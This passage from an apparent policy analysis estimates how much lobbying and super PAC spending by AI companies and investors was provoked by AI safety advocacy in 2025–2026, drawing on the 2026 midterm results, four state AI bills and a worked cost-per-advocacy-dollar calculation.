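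When the spending has more than one cause, an analyst estimating *r* has to compare total opposition with and without the advocacy, rather than divide responsibility among the causes. Suppose that Leading the Future's donors needed both Fairshake's example and the threat of safety bills before they would give. Removing the bills would then have prevented all of the spending, so *r* would be 1, even though advocacy was only one of two causes. If the Senate's rejection of the moratorium would instead have been enough by itself to persuade them to give the same amount, *r* would be 0, even if the safety bills had also angered them.

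#### An observation that would separate the two views

The most useful test would compare what companies spend against safety bills with what they spend against other AI bills that would cost them about as much. Spending should follow the cost of the bill, whoever sponsored it, if companies already had commercial reasons to oppose it. If safety advocates created the opposition, companies and investors should spend far more against bills backed by safety groups than the costs can explain.

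The commenter's question about SB 1047 is an informal version of this test, but it compares public controversy instead of money and includes no estimate of costs. Some evidence favours Levine. Technology companies lobbied intensely in Albany against a social media bill, and TechNet bought advertisements against California's bill on chatbots for children. Neither case provides a total to compare with the spending on SB 1047 or the RAISE Act, and quarterly lobbying reports will not provide one either. Advertising archives and New York's lobbying contracts are more promising because they sometimes connect money to a particular campaign.

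Future elections offer a second test. By late October 2026, Leading the Future had directed almost all of its negative spending at the legislator who wrote a frontier safety law. Levine's view will look stronger if the super PAC spends similar sums in 2028 against the sponsor of a strict law on hiring algorithms or data centres, with no safety group involved. The commenter's view will look stronger if the super PAC attacks only politicians with ties to safety groups.

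### Plausible values for *r*

Until someone runs such tests, any value of *r* is a guess. For companies' federal lobbying against safety rules, a range of 10 to 50 per cent seems reasonable. The value could be as low as 10 per cent because much of that lobbying probably concerns preemption, which companies also want in order to override state laws on other subjects, and because AI lobbying was already growing quickly in 2023. It could be as high as 50 per cent because of the 2024 campaign against existential risk arguments and the state bills that increased the demand for preemption.

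For election money, *r* depends on which spending the analyst counts as opposition. If only the $8 million against Bores counts, *r* could be 60 to 95 per cent, because the network would hardly have attacked him if he had not written the RAISE Act. The donors had already given the money, but without the act the network would have spent it on something this narrow definition excludes. If support for friendly candidates also counts, *r* is more plausibly 10 to 60 per cent, because the network might have spent the same $8 million in a different race, where it would still have counted as opposition. Fairshake's example supports the low end of that range, and Kovacevich's account supports the high end.

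The opposing share *o* and the induced share *r* therefore have to describe the same spending. Multiplying the broadest value of *o*, 93 per cent, by a value of *r* that applies only to the attack on Bores, 95 per cent, would count 88 per cent of Leading the Future's federal independent expenditures as a reaction to safety advocacy. Even Kovacevich, whose account comes closest to supporting so high a figure, blames Anthropic and not the nonprofits that donors fund.

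## Whether dollars track the strength of the opposition

With good values for *o* and *r*, an analyst would know how much money opponents spent in response to safety advocacy, but not how strong their opposition was. Spending is a useful indicator of strength only if the two rise and fall together, and they might not for several reasons.

### Threats that cost nothing

A super PAC that frightens legislators into dropping a bill does not need to attack them. Scott Alexander made this argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, on the day Alex Bores began his campaign for Congress. His model was AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group known for spending millions of dollars to defeat its critics. Politicians know about those campaigns, so the threat of another is enough to deter them from opposing the group.

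Alexander expected Leading the Future to copy the cryptocurrency network Fairshake. In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million on advertisements against Katie Porter, a critic of the industry running for the Senate in California, and she came third in the primary. Alexander conceded that she might have lost anyway, but other politicians still concluded that opposing the industry was politically risky.

Suppose 50 legislators are considering sponsoring a strict AI bill, and a super PAC will spend $8 million (about what Leading the Future spent against Bores) against each one who does. If the threat is weak and five legislators sponsor the bill, the super PAC spends $40 million. If the threat is strong and only one does, it spends $8 million, and if none do, it spends nothing. In this example, lower spending is a sign of stronger opposition.

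Leading the Future could not have carried out such a threat against a large group of legislators who acted together, because its $75.9 million in disclosed donations would have paid for only nine attacks of that size. It also has to attack someone occasionally for the threat to be believed. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White interpreted the spending on the Bores race as a message to other candidates.

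Daniel Eth argued in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that politicians took the threat of AI industry spending into account before Leading the Future existed, because they knew that large AI companies could afford to spend heavily on elections. If he is right, the jump in election spending after August 2025 overstates how much the opposition grew. But the launch probably added to the threat, since watching a super PAC spend $8 million against a colleague is different from knowing that a company could do so.

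Some pressure involves no campaign money and would not appear in any spending total. In 2026 the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill, Axios reported. Fiefia won his June race for the state Senate after months of criticising AI super PACs.

### Money in safe seats

According to Alexander, most industry groups give to the incumbent when the incumbent is sure to win and to both sides when the race is close. He found it hard to explain why safe incumbents want the money. They can pass direct donations on to colleagues in exchange for goodwill, but not a super PAC's advertising. The consultants he asked had no great answer, though one suggested that politicians never believe their seats are safe.

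Money spent on a safe seat has almost no effect on the election result, but it could still help the donor in a committee two years later. A legislator who remembers a group's help may take its call first when a bill comes up. Matt Sledge, who covered the AI super PACs for The Intercept, said in *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the aim might be to buy "a few friends in Congress", because members who can stop regulation may be as useful as members who can pass laws.

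Leading the Future's advertisements fit that aim. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, written for the investigative group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One from the network praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement. Another promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that an advertisement for Gober, which cost about $372,000 to air, did not mention AI explicitly but praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China".

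Safe seats also inflate win rates. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 of its 2026 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Its overall win rate was therefore 91 per cent, but it won only 56 per cent of the races where money was most likely to matter. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to losing campaigns. Any super PAC can raise its win rate by spending small sums on candidates who would win anyway.

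### Spending that draws attention to AI

Visible spending can also hurt the spender. Eth had expected the AI industry to become nearly as dominant in politics as crypto, but he changed his mind when the Public First network appeared. Polls showed that voters in both parties wanted more AI regulation, although few voted on the issue. He thought a public fight between two rich networks would make AI a more prominent issue, so politicians would have to listen more to voters and less to donors, and that the networks' combined effect might even favour regulation.

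Eth also thought that money from Leading the Future could hurt the candidates it supported by making them seem to side against the public. Bores was already campaigning on the network's opposition to him. According to Bot Mutiny, he said after losing that the money spent on the race had raised AI's profile as an issue, though he has an obvious reason to see it that way.

If Eth is right, the harm per opposing dollar, *h*, falls as spending becomes more visible. A super PAC can limit this effect by keeping AI out of its advertisements, but it cannot stop reporters or rival candidates from bringing up AI.

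### The November 2026 results

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. They took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for the AI industry*) and more than 40 House seats (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). AI super PACs on all sides had spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

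Leading the Future's unspent cash was a poor predictor of its later spending. In July, Axios took the network's $31 million reserve as a sign that the biggest spending might be still to come. The network then spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million, according to Stan. That was more than a quarter of its disclosed donations.

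Sledge found that, by late October, only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Five per cent of the $59.2 million that the two main networks had spent by then is about $3 million. Most of the primary money went to races whose outcome was in doubt, above all the Bores race, so the other 95 per cent did not all go to safe seats.

The table lists the closest general-election races in which Leading the Future backed a candidate, and some of Public First's. Amounts and vote shares come from Sataua, except the amounts for Laurie Buckhout and Rhett Marques, which come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Vote shares are from the morning after the election, and a dash means neither source gives one.

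| Race | Candidate | Backed by | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st, House | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina 1st, House | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | $509,000, in her primary | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida 25th, House | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
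| Florida 25th, House | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost, 46.4% to 51.5% |
| Alabama 2nd, House | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First | $960,000, in his primary | Lost, – |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Leading the Future won one of its four races in the table, and about 96 per cent of the money it spent on them went to the three it lost. Gage says that the super PAC lost every competitive general-election race it entered, but that is true only if Moskowitz's five-point win doesn't count as competitive.

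The AI industry spent more on South Carolina than on any other competitive general-election race. It backed Graham, who lost by more than four points to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Published totals for spending in support of Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million, perhaps because they cover different dates or groups. Some of the money helped her through a primary runoff, which may be why the totals exceed the $3 million implied by Sledge's 5 per cent. Another possible reason is that forecasters did not yet rate the seat as contested when he did his analysis.

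Graham's defeat looks like the backfire that Eth predicted, but Republicans also lost where AI groups had spent very little. The groups spent $81,000 supporting Senator Roger Marshall in Kansas, where a Democrat won a Senate seat for the first time since 1932. Before the vote, Rouhandeh (2026) argued in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that the industry spent heavily on Graham because it was desperate to keep its allies, which would mean it spent the most where it was weakest.

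Party explains the results better than the source of the money does. Gage lists four more winners backed by Public First, all Democrats, and two more losers, both Republicans. Adding them to the table gives 13 candidates. All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First with less than a third as much AI money.

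Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, was one of the Democratic winners. Leading the Future had spent almost all of its negative federal money against Bores, so it can have spent little or nothing against Wiener. If the network wanted to punish legislators who write safety laws, it would seem to have had reason to attack him too, but it may have thought he was sure to win, or that attacking Bores had been a mistake.

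By Gage's count, all six of the industry's allies targeted by Tomorrow Together and all five targeted by Guardrails Alliance lost. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both lists, so the "11 for 11" record covers ten people, nine of them Republicans running in a Democratic wave year. Gage warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate.

Neither main network admitted failure. Leading the Future said it was committed to a "multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would show "who actually cares". Brad Carson of Public First said, "We showed our might", although most of the Republicans his network backed had lost. Sam Altman of OpenAI, however, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

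### Why the industry held back

Leading the Future may have stayed out of close races because voters had turned against AI. Sledge links the pullback to public anger over data centres and the threat to jobs. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

Public opposition to AI data centres was widespread. Seven in ten Americans opposed one in their own community, according to a Gallup poll cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, about 14 times what Leading the Future spent on the general election. Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative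 election* (Merchant, 2026). Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

It is less certain how much this affected races for Congress. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that 56 per cent of voters in one poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named corruption, the cost of living or the Iran war. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published had records favourable to AI, but that figure means little without knowing the share of re-elected Republicans who had similar records.

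The pullback may have other causes. Eth had noted that money has more effect in primaries. Leading the Future also wants allies in both parties, and joining a fight for control of Congress could alienate some of them. But crypto groups faced the same considerations, and about $72 million, or more than 40 per cent of the crypto industry's midterm spending, still went to Fairshake's competitive general-election races. That makes an explanation specific to AI, such as public anger, more likely. The comparison is weak, however, because most of the crypto money went to a single Senate race in Ohio.

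If public anger caused the pullback, the fall in spending is weak evidence of how much the donors dislike safety rules. They may have decided only that election advertising was a bad way to fight those rules. Safety advocates could not take credit for the pullback either, because the anger was mostly about electricity bills, water and jobs. In the simple contest model, spending can also fall once pressure from other sources grows large enough.

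Some of the effort may have moved to federal lobbying, which reached record levels at OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia just as election spending slowed. But those totals cover every subject the three companies lobby on, not just safety rules.

### Spending and the fate of four bills

Elections measure opposition to safety rules only indirectly. If spending tracked the strength of that opposition, the bills that drew the most opposing money should have fared worst, other things being equal.

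| Bill | Reported political spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | More than $10.7 million by Google in one quarter, on all state matters | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California | About $8.8 million by five companies in 2025, on all state matters | Signed, after legislators dropped audits and cut penalties |
| RAISE Act, New York | At least $367,000 in contracts and advertising by one coalition, partly on other bills | Signed, with much of the text replaced |
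| SB 315, Illinois | Not known | Signed, with annual outside audits |

At face value, the figures fit the idea that spending tracks the strength of the opposition. The bill with the largest spending total was vetoed, and New York's law, with the smallest known total, has a shorter reporting deadline and a higher maximum penalty than California's.

The pattern does not hold once Google's payments to two associations are excluded, as they were probably for campaigns on other bills. Without them, Google spent about $1 million in the quarter when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It spent about $2.8 million in the second half of 2025, when he signed SB 53, or $1.4 million a quarter, so it spent more per quarter when it lost.

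The bills were also very different, since SB 1047 would have banned the release of dangerous models and none of the three later laws contains such a ban. A legislator who leaves one out to avoid a fight has already given opponents much of what they want, but that concession doesn't appear in any filing. Newsom's veto and the advice of his expert group could explain the change equally well, so the milder bills don't prove that fear of the industry's money caused it.

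In New York, a coalition with modest known spending was on the winning side when Hochul replaced much of the RAISE Act. She was also hearing from trade groups, investors and donors, and President Trump had just signed his order against state AI laws. In Illinois, SB 315, the strictest of the three laws, passed with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, so any money those two companies spent on it would count as support for the law rather than opposition.

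Four cases can establish very little, and only three have spending figures. Three bills can be ranked in six ways, so if spending had no effect, the ranking by money would still match the ranking by outcome one time in six. A figure for Illinois that fitted the pattern would reduce that to one in 24 only if the cases were independent, and they are not. Wiener wrote two of the bills, Hochul borrowed California's wording, and Illinois legislators could learn from both states. The public also became more hostile to AI between the first bill and the last.

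### How far a rise or fall should move an estimate

A change in total spending should only slightly change an estimate of the opposition's strength. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that opposition strengthened over the past year. Stronger opposition might lead to higher spending only 60 per cent of the time, since a successful threat to spend makes some spending unnecessary. Spending might also rise 50 per cent of the time without any strengthening, because the companies are growing. A rise would then increase the analyst's estimate from 50 to about 55 per cent, and a fall would reduce it to about 44 per cent.

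Spending to attack the sponsors of safety bills is hard to explain by an interest in chips or energy, so an increase in it is better evidence of hostility than an increase in support for incumbents in safe seats. But more attacks could also mean that fewer legislators are afraid to sponsor these bills. An analyst should therefore check whether legislators are introducing more safety bills or fewer before concluding that the opposition has become more effective.

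How to interpret a fall in spending depends on where the money went. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it will be active in 2028, so its quiet autumn is not a good reason to lower the estimate of the opposition's strength. Refunds to donors, such as the $25 million that Meta's state super PACs returned in 2026, are a somewhat better reason, although Meta could easily give the money again.

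Every extra dollar spent still counts, so *I* rises if safety advocacy caused the increase. But the harm, *I* × *h*, does not necessarily rise. The $4.8 million spent on Graham did not keep her in the Senate, and it helped give her opponent a nickname to use against her.

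## A worked estimate of the spending that safety advocacy provoked

Safety advocacy provoked roughly $17 million of opposing spending between January 2025 and autumn 2026, based on central guesses, with a range from about $2 million to $74 million. For each of five streams of money, the calculation multiplies reported spending *S* by the opposing share *o* and the induced share *r*. The values of *o* and *r* are judgements informed by public records, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

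### The five streams

OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft spent about $120 million on federal lobbying from January 2025 to September 2026. About $64 million of that was in 2025, based on Issue One's figures of $16.62 million for Alphabet and $10.1 million for Microsoft, which the news site Raw Story reported. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives about $4 million less for the two companies together. Most of the 2026 figures also come from Issue One, so using its 2025 figures makes the two years more consistent.

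The six companies spent $17.7 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Issue One figures in Tech Oversight's *$653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists*, and $18.7 million in the second. The third-quarter total of $19.4 million is partly an estimate. It includes $5.9 million from Meta, nearly $6 million from OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia combined, and $7.5 million for Alphabet and Microsoft, which assumes those two spent their first-half quarterly average.

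*K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, by Bloomberg Government's count, and more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026. If the next two quarters matched the first, the total from January 2025 through September 2026 would be about $289 million.

The 2025 and 2026 fee figures may not be comparable. Oprysko reports a 36 per cent rise from a year earlier, which implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025. But Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) put the first three quarters of that year at almost $92 million. The second and third quarters would then have averaged less than $27 million, well below the fourth quarter's $37.2 million. A broader search in 2026 is a likelier explanation than a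 mid-year dip of that size. Counted the older way, fees in 2026 were probably about $42 million a quarter, which would lower the central estimate by only $0.2 million.

The third stream is the Leading the Future network, which raised $80.8 million by Citation Needed's count. The fourth is state election groups, with $65 million from Meta for its own committees, $17 million spent by California Leads and $24 million spent by Grow California.

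State lobbying is the least well documented. Technology companies spent $39 million on California politics in 2025, but more than $25 million of that was Meta's contributions to committees. That leaves at most $14 million for lobbying and other activities. At the same pace, the first nine months of 2026 would add $10.5 million. The American Innovators Network's known contracts and advertising in New York add about $0.4 million. The estimate omits lobbying in other states, but this is partly offset because the California figure includes cryptocurrency companies.

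### Removing the overlaps

| Stream | Starting total | Subtracted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying by six companies | $120 million | Nothing | $120 million |
| Lobbying firms' fees for AI work | $289 million | $17 million that the six companies paid | $272 million |
| Leading the Future network | $80.8 million | $5 million counted twice; $35.2 million unspent or used for other purposes | $40.6 million |
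| State election groups | $106 million | $25 million refunded to Meta; $17 million for California Leads; $24 million for Grow California | $40 million |
| State lobbying | $50 million | $25 million of Meta's election contributions | $25 million |
| Total | $646 million | $148 million | $498 million |

The six companies' own lobbying reports already include what they paid outside firms. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft paid such firms $772,000 for AI-related work, Anthropic $490,000 and OpenAI $330,000, according to Oprysko. The start-up Coretsu ranked second among all clients, with $610,000, and Anthropic ranked fourth. So at most one of Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia could have paid more than Anthropic, and none could have paid more than Coretsu. Together, the six therefore paid at most about $3.2 million, or 6 per cent of the $53 million. Applying 6 per cent to the whole period gives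 the $17 million.

These payments also help explain why POGO's lobbying totals are so high. POGO's second-quarter total exceeded the companies' own reports by $1.7 million. Anthropic and OpenAI paid outside firms about half that amount, $820,000, in the first quarter, so double counting now looks more likely.

The $40.6 million for Leading the Future consists of $37.6 million of independent expenditures in federal races and $3 million for a committee supporting Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. The public radio station WYSU (2026) calls Florida a hotspot in the state-level fight over AI regulation, so the $3 million belongs in the total.

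California Leads got most of its money from Meta and Google. Subtracting all $17 million avoids counting Meta's money twice but also removes Google's contribution. Grow California is mainly a cryptocurrency group, and one of its two main donors, Chris Larsen, also helped pay for the campaign to elect Alex Bores.

The $40 million left for state election groups is all Meta's, and it is closer to an upper limit than to actual spending. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned online tracker, had found only $1.9 million of spending by Meta's groups when Leading the Future had spent $26.3 million.

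### Choosing the shares

For federal lobbying by the six companies, the central value of *o* is 7 per cent, because at most three of the roughly 40 bills in Meta's first-quarter report for 2026 bear on safety rules. The high value of 20 per cent allows for quarters when preemption was a bigger issue, such as the second quarter of 2025. Issue One's *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes* reports that large technology companies were pushing the moratorium on state laws in that quarter. The central value of *r* is 25 per cent, because companies also want preemption to override state rules on subjects such as children's use of chatbots.

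The lobbying firms' other clients are much more varied, so *o* is only 3 per cent in the central case. Oprysko found that many newcomers wanted government contracts or to keep up with events. At least one client in Bloomberg Government's account, the Israeli company Bria AI, had endorsed a bill to let people sue AI companies. The high value is 10 per cent because preemption was a dominant lobbying subject in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026).

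The range for *r* is the same as for the six companies. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist whose firm represents Amazon, attributed the growth in AI lobbying to concrete government action, including bills in Congress and President Trump's cybersecurity order. Safety groups could have influenced only part of that government action.

*o* should be much higher for Leading the Future. The low value, 40 per cent, includes the $8.2 million spent against Bores and a quarter of the money for friendly candidates. The central value, 70 per cent, includes two-thirds of that money, and the high value, 94 per cent, includes everything except the $2.5 million that the network's data-centre committee spent. Counting all the support for friendly candidates as opposition probably overstates the opposition. *What AI companies want*, an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, notes that both AI networks back some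 guardrails and differ most over preemption.

The central value of *r* for the network is 30 per cent because other industries have built similar super PACs without any AI safety movement to oppose. By the end of March 2026, online betting companies had given $43 million to theirs, nearly as much as the $50 million of corporate money in Leading the Future, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*. The high value is 60 per cent because Bores's safety bill clearly influenced the network's choice of target. The values for the attack on Bores alone are higher still, but they do not fit the network's other spending.

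For Meta's state election money, *o* ranges from 10 to 80 per cent. The company said it wanted to elect politicians who favour light AI regulation, but most of California's AI bills were not about catastrophic risk. The central value of *r* is 25 per cent, because Meta also had state rules on young users to fight.

For state lobbying, the central value of *o* is 10 per cent, because companies were also lobbying on privacy, on data centres and on dozens of other bills. The central value of *r* is 50 per cent, higher than for the other streams, because safety groups sponsored SB 53 and without them there might have been no such bill to oppose. But Newsom had asked for new proposals after his 2024 veto, so legislators might have acted without those groups, which is why *r* is not set above 50 per cent.

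### The result

Each cell with three figures gives the low, central and high values in that order.

| Stream | *S* | *o* | *r* | Induced opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying by six companies | $120 million | 1%, 7%, 20% | 10%, 25%, 50% | $0.1 million, $2.1 million, $12.0 million |
| Lobbying firms' fees | $272 million | 0.5%, 3%, 10% | 10%, 25%, 50% | $0.1 million, $2.0 million, $13.6 million |
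| Leading the Future | $40.6 million | 40%, 70%, 94% | 10%, 30%, 60% | $1.6 million, $8.5 million, $22.9 million |
| State election groups | $40 million | 10%, 30%, 80% | 10%, 25%, 60% | $0.4 million, $3.0 million, $19.2 million |
| State lobbying | $25 million | 1%, 10%, 30% | 20%, 50%, 80% | $0.1 million, $1.3 million, $6.0 million |
| Total | $498 million | | | $2.3 million, $16.9 million, $73.7 million |

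Leading the Future accounts for half of the central estimate but only 8 per cent of the spending. Lobbying firms' fees make up more than half of the spending but only 12 per cent of the estimate.

The range reaches its ends only if all ten shares are at their lowest or highest values at once. If the errors in the five streams were unrelated, some would cancel out. Squaring each stream's distance from its central value, adding the squares and taking the square root gives a narrower range of about $9 million to $44 million. But the errors probably are related, which makes this range somewhat too narrow. For example, if companies would have fought AI regulation just as hard without safety groups, *r* is too high in every stream.

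The next table shows how the total changes when one share varies and the others stay at their central values. It lists the six shares that affect the total most.

| Share | Total at low value | Total at high value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* for Leading the Future | $11.2 million | $25.4 million | $14.2 million |
| *o* for Meta's state election money | $14.9 million | $21.9 million | $7.0 million |
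| *o* for Leading the Future | $13.3 million | $19.8 million | $6.6 million |
| *o* for lobbying firms' fees | $15.2 million | $21.7 million | $6.5 million |
| *r* for Meta's state election money | $15.1 million | $21.1 million | $6.0 million |
| *o* for the six companies' federal lobbying | $15.1 million | $20.8 million | $5.7 million |

The induced share for Leading the Future affects the estimate about twice as much as any other assumption. That share depends on what a few donors would have done if safety groups had stayed out of politics. Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans gave almost all of the network's money, so better evidence about their reasons for giving would improve the estimate more than another year of lobbying data.

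### The naive and narrow methods

Counting every starting total as backlash would give $646 million, about 38 times the central estimate. Removing the overlaps but keeping *o* and *r* at 100 per cent would still give $498 million, or 29 times the central estimate. Most of the error therefore comes from treating all political spending as a reaction to safety advocacy, and much less comes from double counting.

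Analysts can easily make this mistake with published totals. Tech Oversight's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) reported in June that 17 committees had raised more than $237 million and spent more than $54 million. An analyst who used the amount raised would count more than $4 for every dollar the committees had spent, even before considering what the money was for.

The narrowest method counts only money spent against the sponsors of safety laws. Almost all of the known total is the $8.2 million spent against Bores, which is about half of the central estimate.

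The low estimate, however, is only $2.3 million, which is below the narrow figure because it assumes that Leading the Future's donors would have spent 90 per cent of their opposing money anyway, perhaps on other races. The narrow method counts all the spending against Bores, even if the RAISE Act only changed the target. It measures spending against safety legislators, which is easier to check but shows little about how much extra money advocacy drew into politics.

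### How much did safety groups spend?

Estimating how much of the reaction one campaign provoked requires a figure for all safety advocacy in the same period. No public record provides one, so the table combines partial records with guesses.

| Safety advocacy spending | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal election spending | $22 million | $35 million | $41 million |
| Public First Action's other work | $15 million | $35 million | $85 million |
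| Other safety groups | $10 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| Total | $47 million | $90 million | $166 million |

The low figure for election spending is what the Public First super PACs are known to have spent. The high figure is the $79 million that all AI super PACs spent on congressional races, minus Leading the Future's $37.6 million. Stan took the $79 million total from Molly White's tracker. The high figure may include money from groups that are not safety advocates.

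Public First Action's claimed fundraising and Anthropic's second gift come to about $100 million. Subtracting the roughly $15 million that the nonprofit gave to its super PACs leaves a high estimate of $85 million for everything else, assuming it spent all the money. The low estimate is the announced cost of its project to win conservative support.

The figures for other groups are guesses. Their federal lobbying appears small. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, for example, spent $310,000 on it in 2025. These groups spend more on staff, advertising and work in the states, but they do not report that spending in one place.

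### The charge to a $10 million campaign

Dividing $16.9 million by $90 million gives 19 cents of provoked opposition spending for each dollar of advocacy. At that rate, a hypothetical $10 million campaign would provoke about $1.9 million in opposition spending. The table divides the other totals by the same $90 million.

| Method | Total | Per advocacy dollar | Charge to a $10 million campaign |
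|---|---|---|---|
| Every starting total | $646 million | $7.18 | $72 million |
| Every dollar after removing overlaps | $498 million | $5.53 | $55 million |
| High estimate | $73.7 million | $0.82 | $8.2 million |
| Central estimate | $16.9 million | $0.19 | $1.9 million |
| Only attacks on sponsors | $8.2 million | $0.09 | $0.9 million |
| Low estimate | $2.3 million | $0.03 | $0.3 million |

Uncertainty about the $90 million widens the range further. Dividing the low estimate of the reaction by the high estimate of advocacy gives just over 1 cent per dollar of advocacy, while dividing the high estimate of the reaction by the low estimate of advocacy gives $1.57. The central figure of 19 cents is a little over half of Eric Neyman's guess of 34 cents for early donations to Bores.

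Much of the $90 million was a reaction to Leading the Future, so it cannot have caused that network's launch. When Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action, it cited the "vast resources" that had gone to opponents of AI regulation, according to WYSU. Leaving out election spending and Public First Action reduces the safety advocacy total to $20 million and raises the estimate of induced opposition to about 85 cents per dollar of advocacy, or $8.5 million for the campaign.

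Even that figure may be too low for the earliest advocates. The 2024 campaign for SB 1047 came before the period began, but some of the opposition it provoked probably came in 2025 and 2026. An analyst who added earlier advocacy to the denominator would also have to add the opposing money from those years.

### Why the next campaign may differ from the average

The average is taken across all safety groups, but the next $10 million may provoke much more or much less than that. In the simple contest model, opponents react most to the first pressure for regulation and less as the total grows. Voters' anger about data centres and jobs had already added a lot of pressure by late 2026, which suggests that the next campaign would provoke a smaller response.

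How a campaign spends its money could matter as much as how much it spends. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *The Flood* that money flowing through a few visible groups makes safety advocacy easy for opponents to identify, raise money against and attack. He expects the same amount to provoke less if it is spread across many organisations with different political allies. On this view, spending $10 million on another super PAC fight like the Bores race would provoke more opposing spending than dividing it among policy groups that conservatives, unions and technology supporters each trust.

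Leicht also notes that opponents do not have to match a campaign dollar for dollar to defeat it. If he is right, the induced spending could stay low even when the opposition is effective. He argues for a wider range of groups but acknowledges that one large group with a single strategy may be better at winning a particular fight. He also liked the June 2026 federal draft that prominent safety groups opposed, so he has a reason to want that wider range.

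The response would also depend on what the campaign demands. OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's audit law, so a campaign for similar laws elsewhere might provoke little new opposition from them. A campaign to ban the release of dangerous models, as SB 1047 would have done, would threaten the companies' main products. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million, so it could pay for a quick attack without finding new donors.

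### Updating the estimate each quarter

1. Add the six companies' own federal lobbying totals, using the latest version of any amended report.
2. Add lobbying firms' AI fees when Bloomberg Government publishes a new count, and subtract what the six companies paid. Check whether the search terms have changed.
3. Add Leading the Future's new independent expenditures and its payments to state committees. Leave out donations and transfers between its federal super PACs.
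4. Add new state lobbying and Meta's new contributions to state election groups, less any refunds.
5. Update safety advocacy spending for the same months, including new tax returns from nonprofits.
6. Change *o* only when filings or public statements reveal new bills or positions, and *r* only when there is new evidence about motives.
7. Recalculate the low, central and high totals, and record separately how much of each change came from new spending and how much from new judgements.

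A single quarter's rise or fall in spending does not justify changing the shares. Nvidia's lobbying spending fell from $1.9 million to $1.4 million in the last quarter of 2025, and OpenAI's fell from $920,000 to $890,000, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Both companies then set spending records in 2026.

The first update should use the super PACs' post-election reports. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, according to Stan, but had spent $7.4 million by 26 October. The remaining $2.6 million would add about $0.5 million to the central estimate.

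Dollar amounts per issue in federal lobbying reports would be the most useful new disclosure, especially if filers also had to name each bill and their position on it. With *r* at its central values, uncertainty about *o* in the two federal lobbying streams gives the total a range about $12 million wide, and such reports could remove most of that uncertainty. They would not help estimate *r* for Leading the Future. The best evidence for that would be the donors' messages from the summer of 2025, if a lawsuit or an investigation made them public, or a comparison with the network's spending against equally costly AI bills that safety groups did not back.
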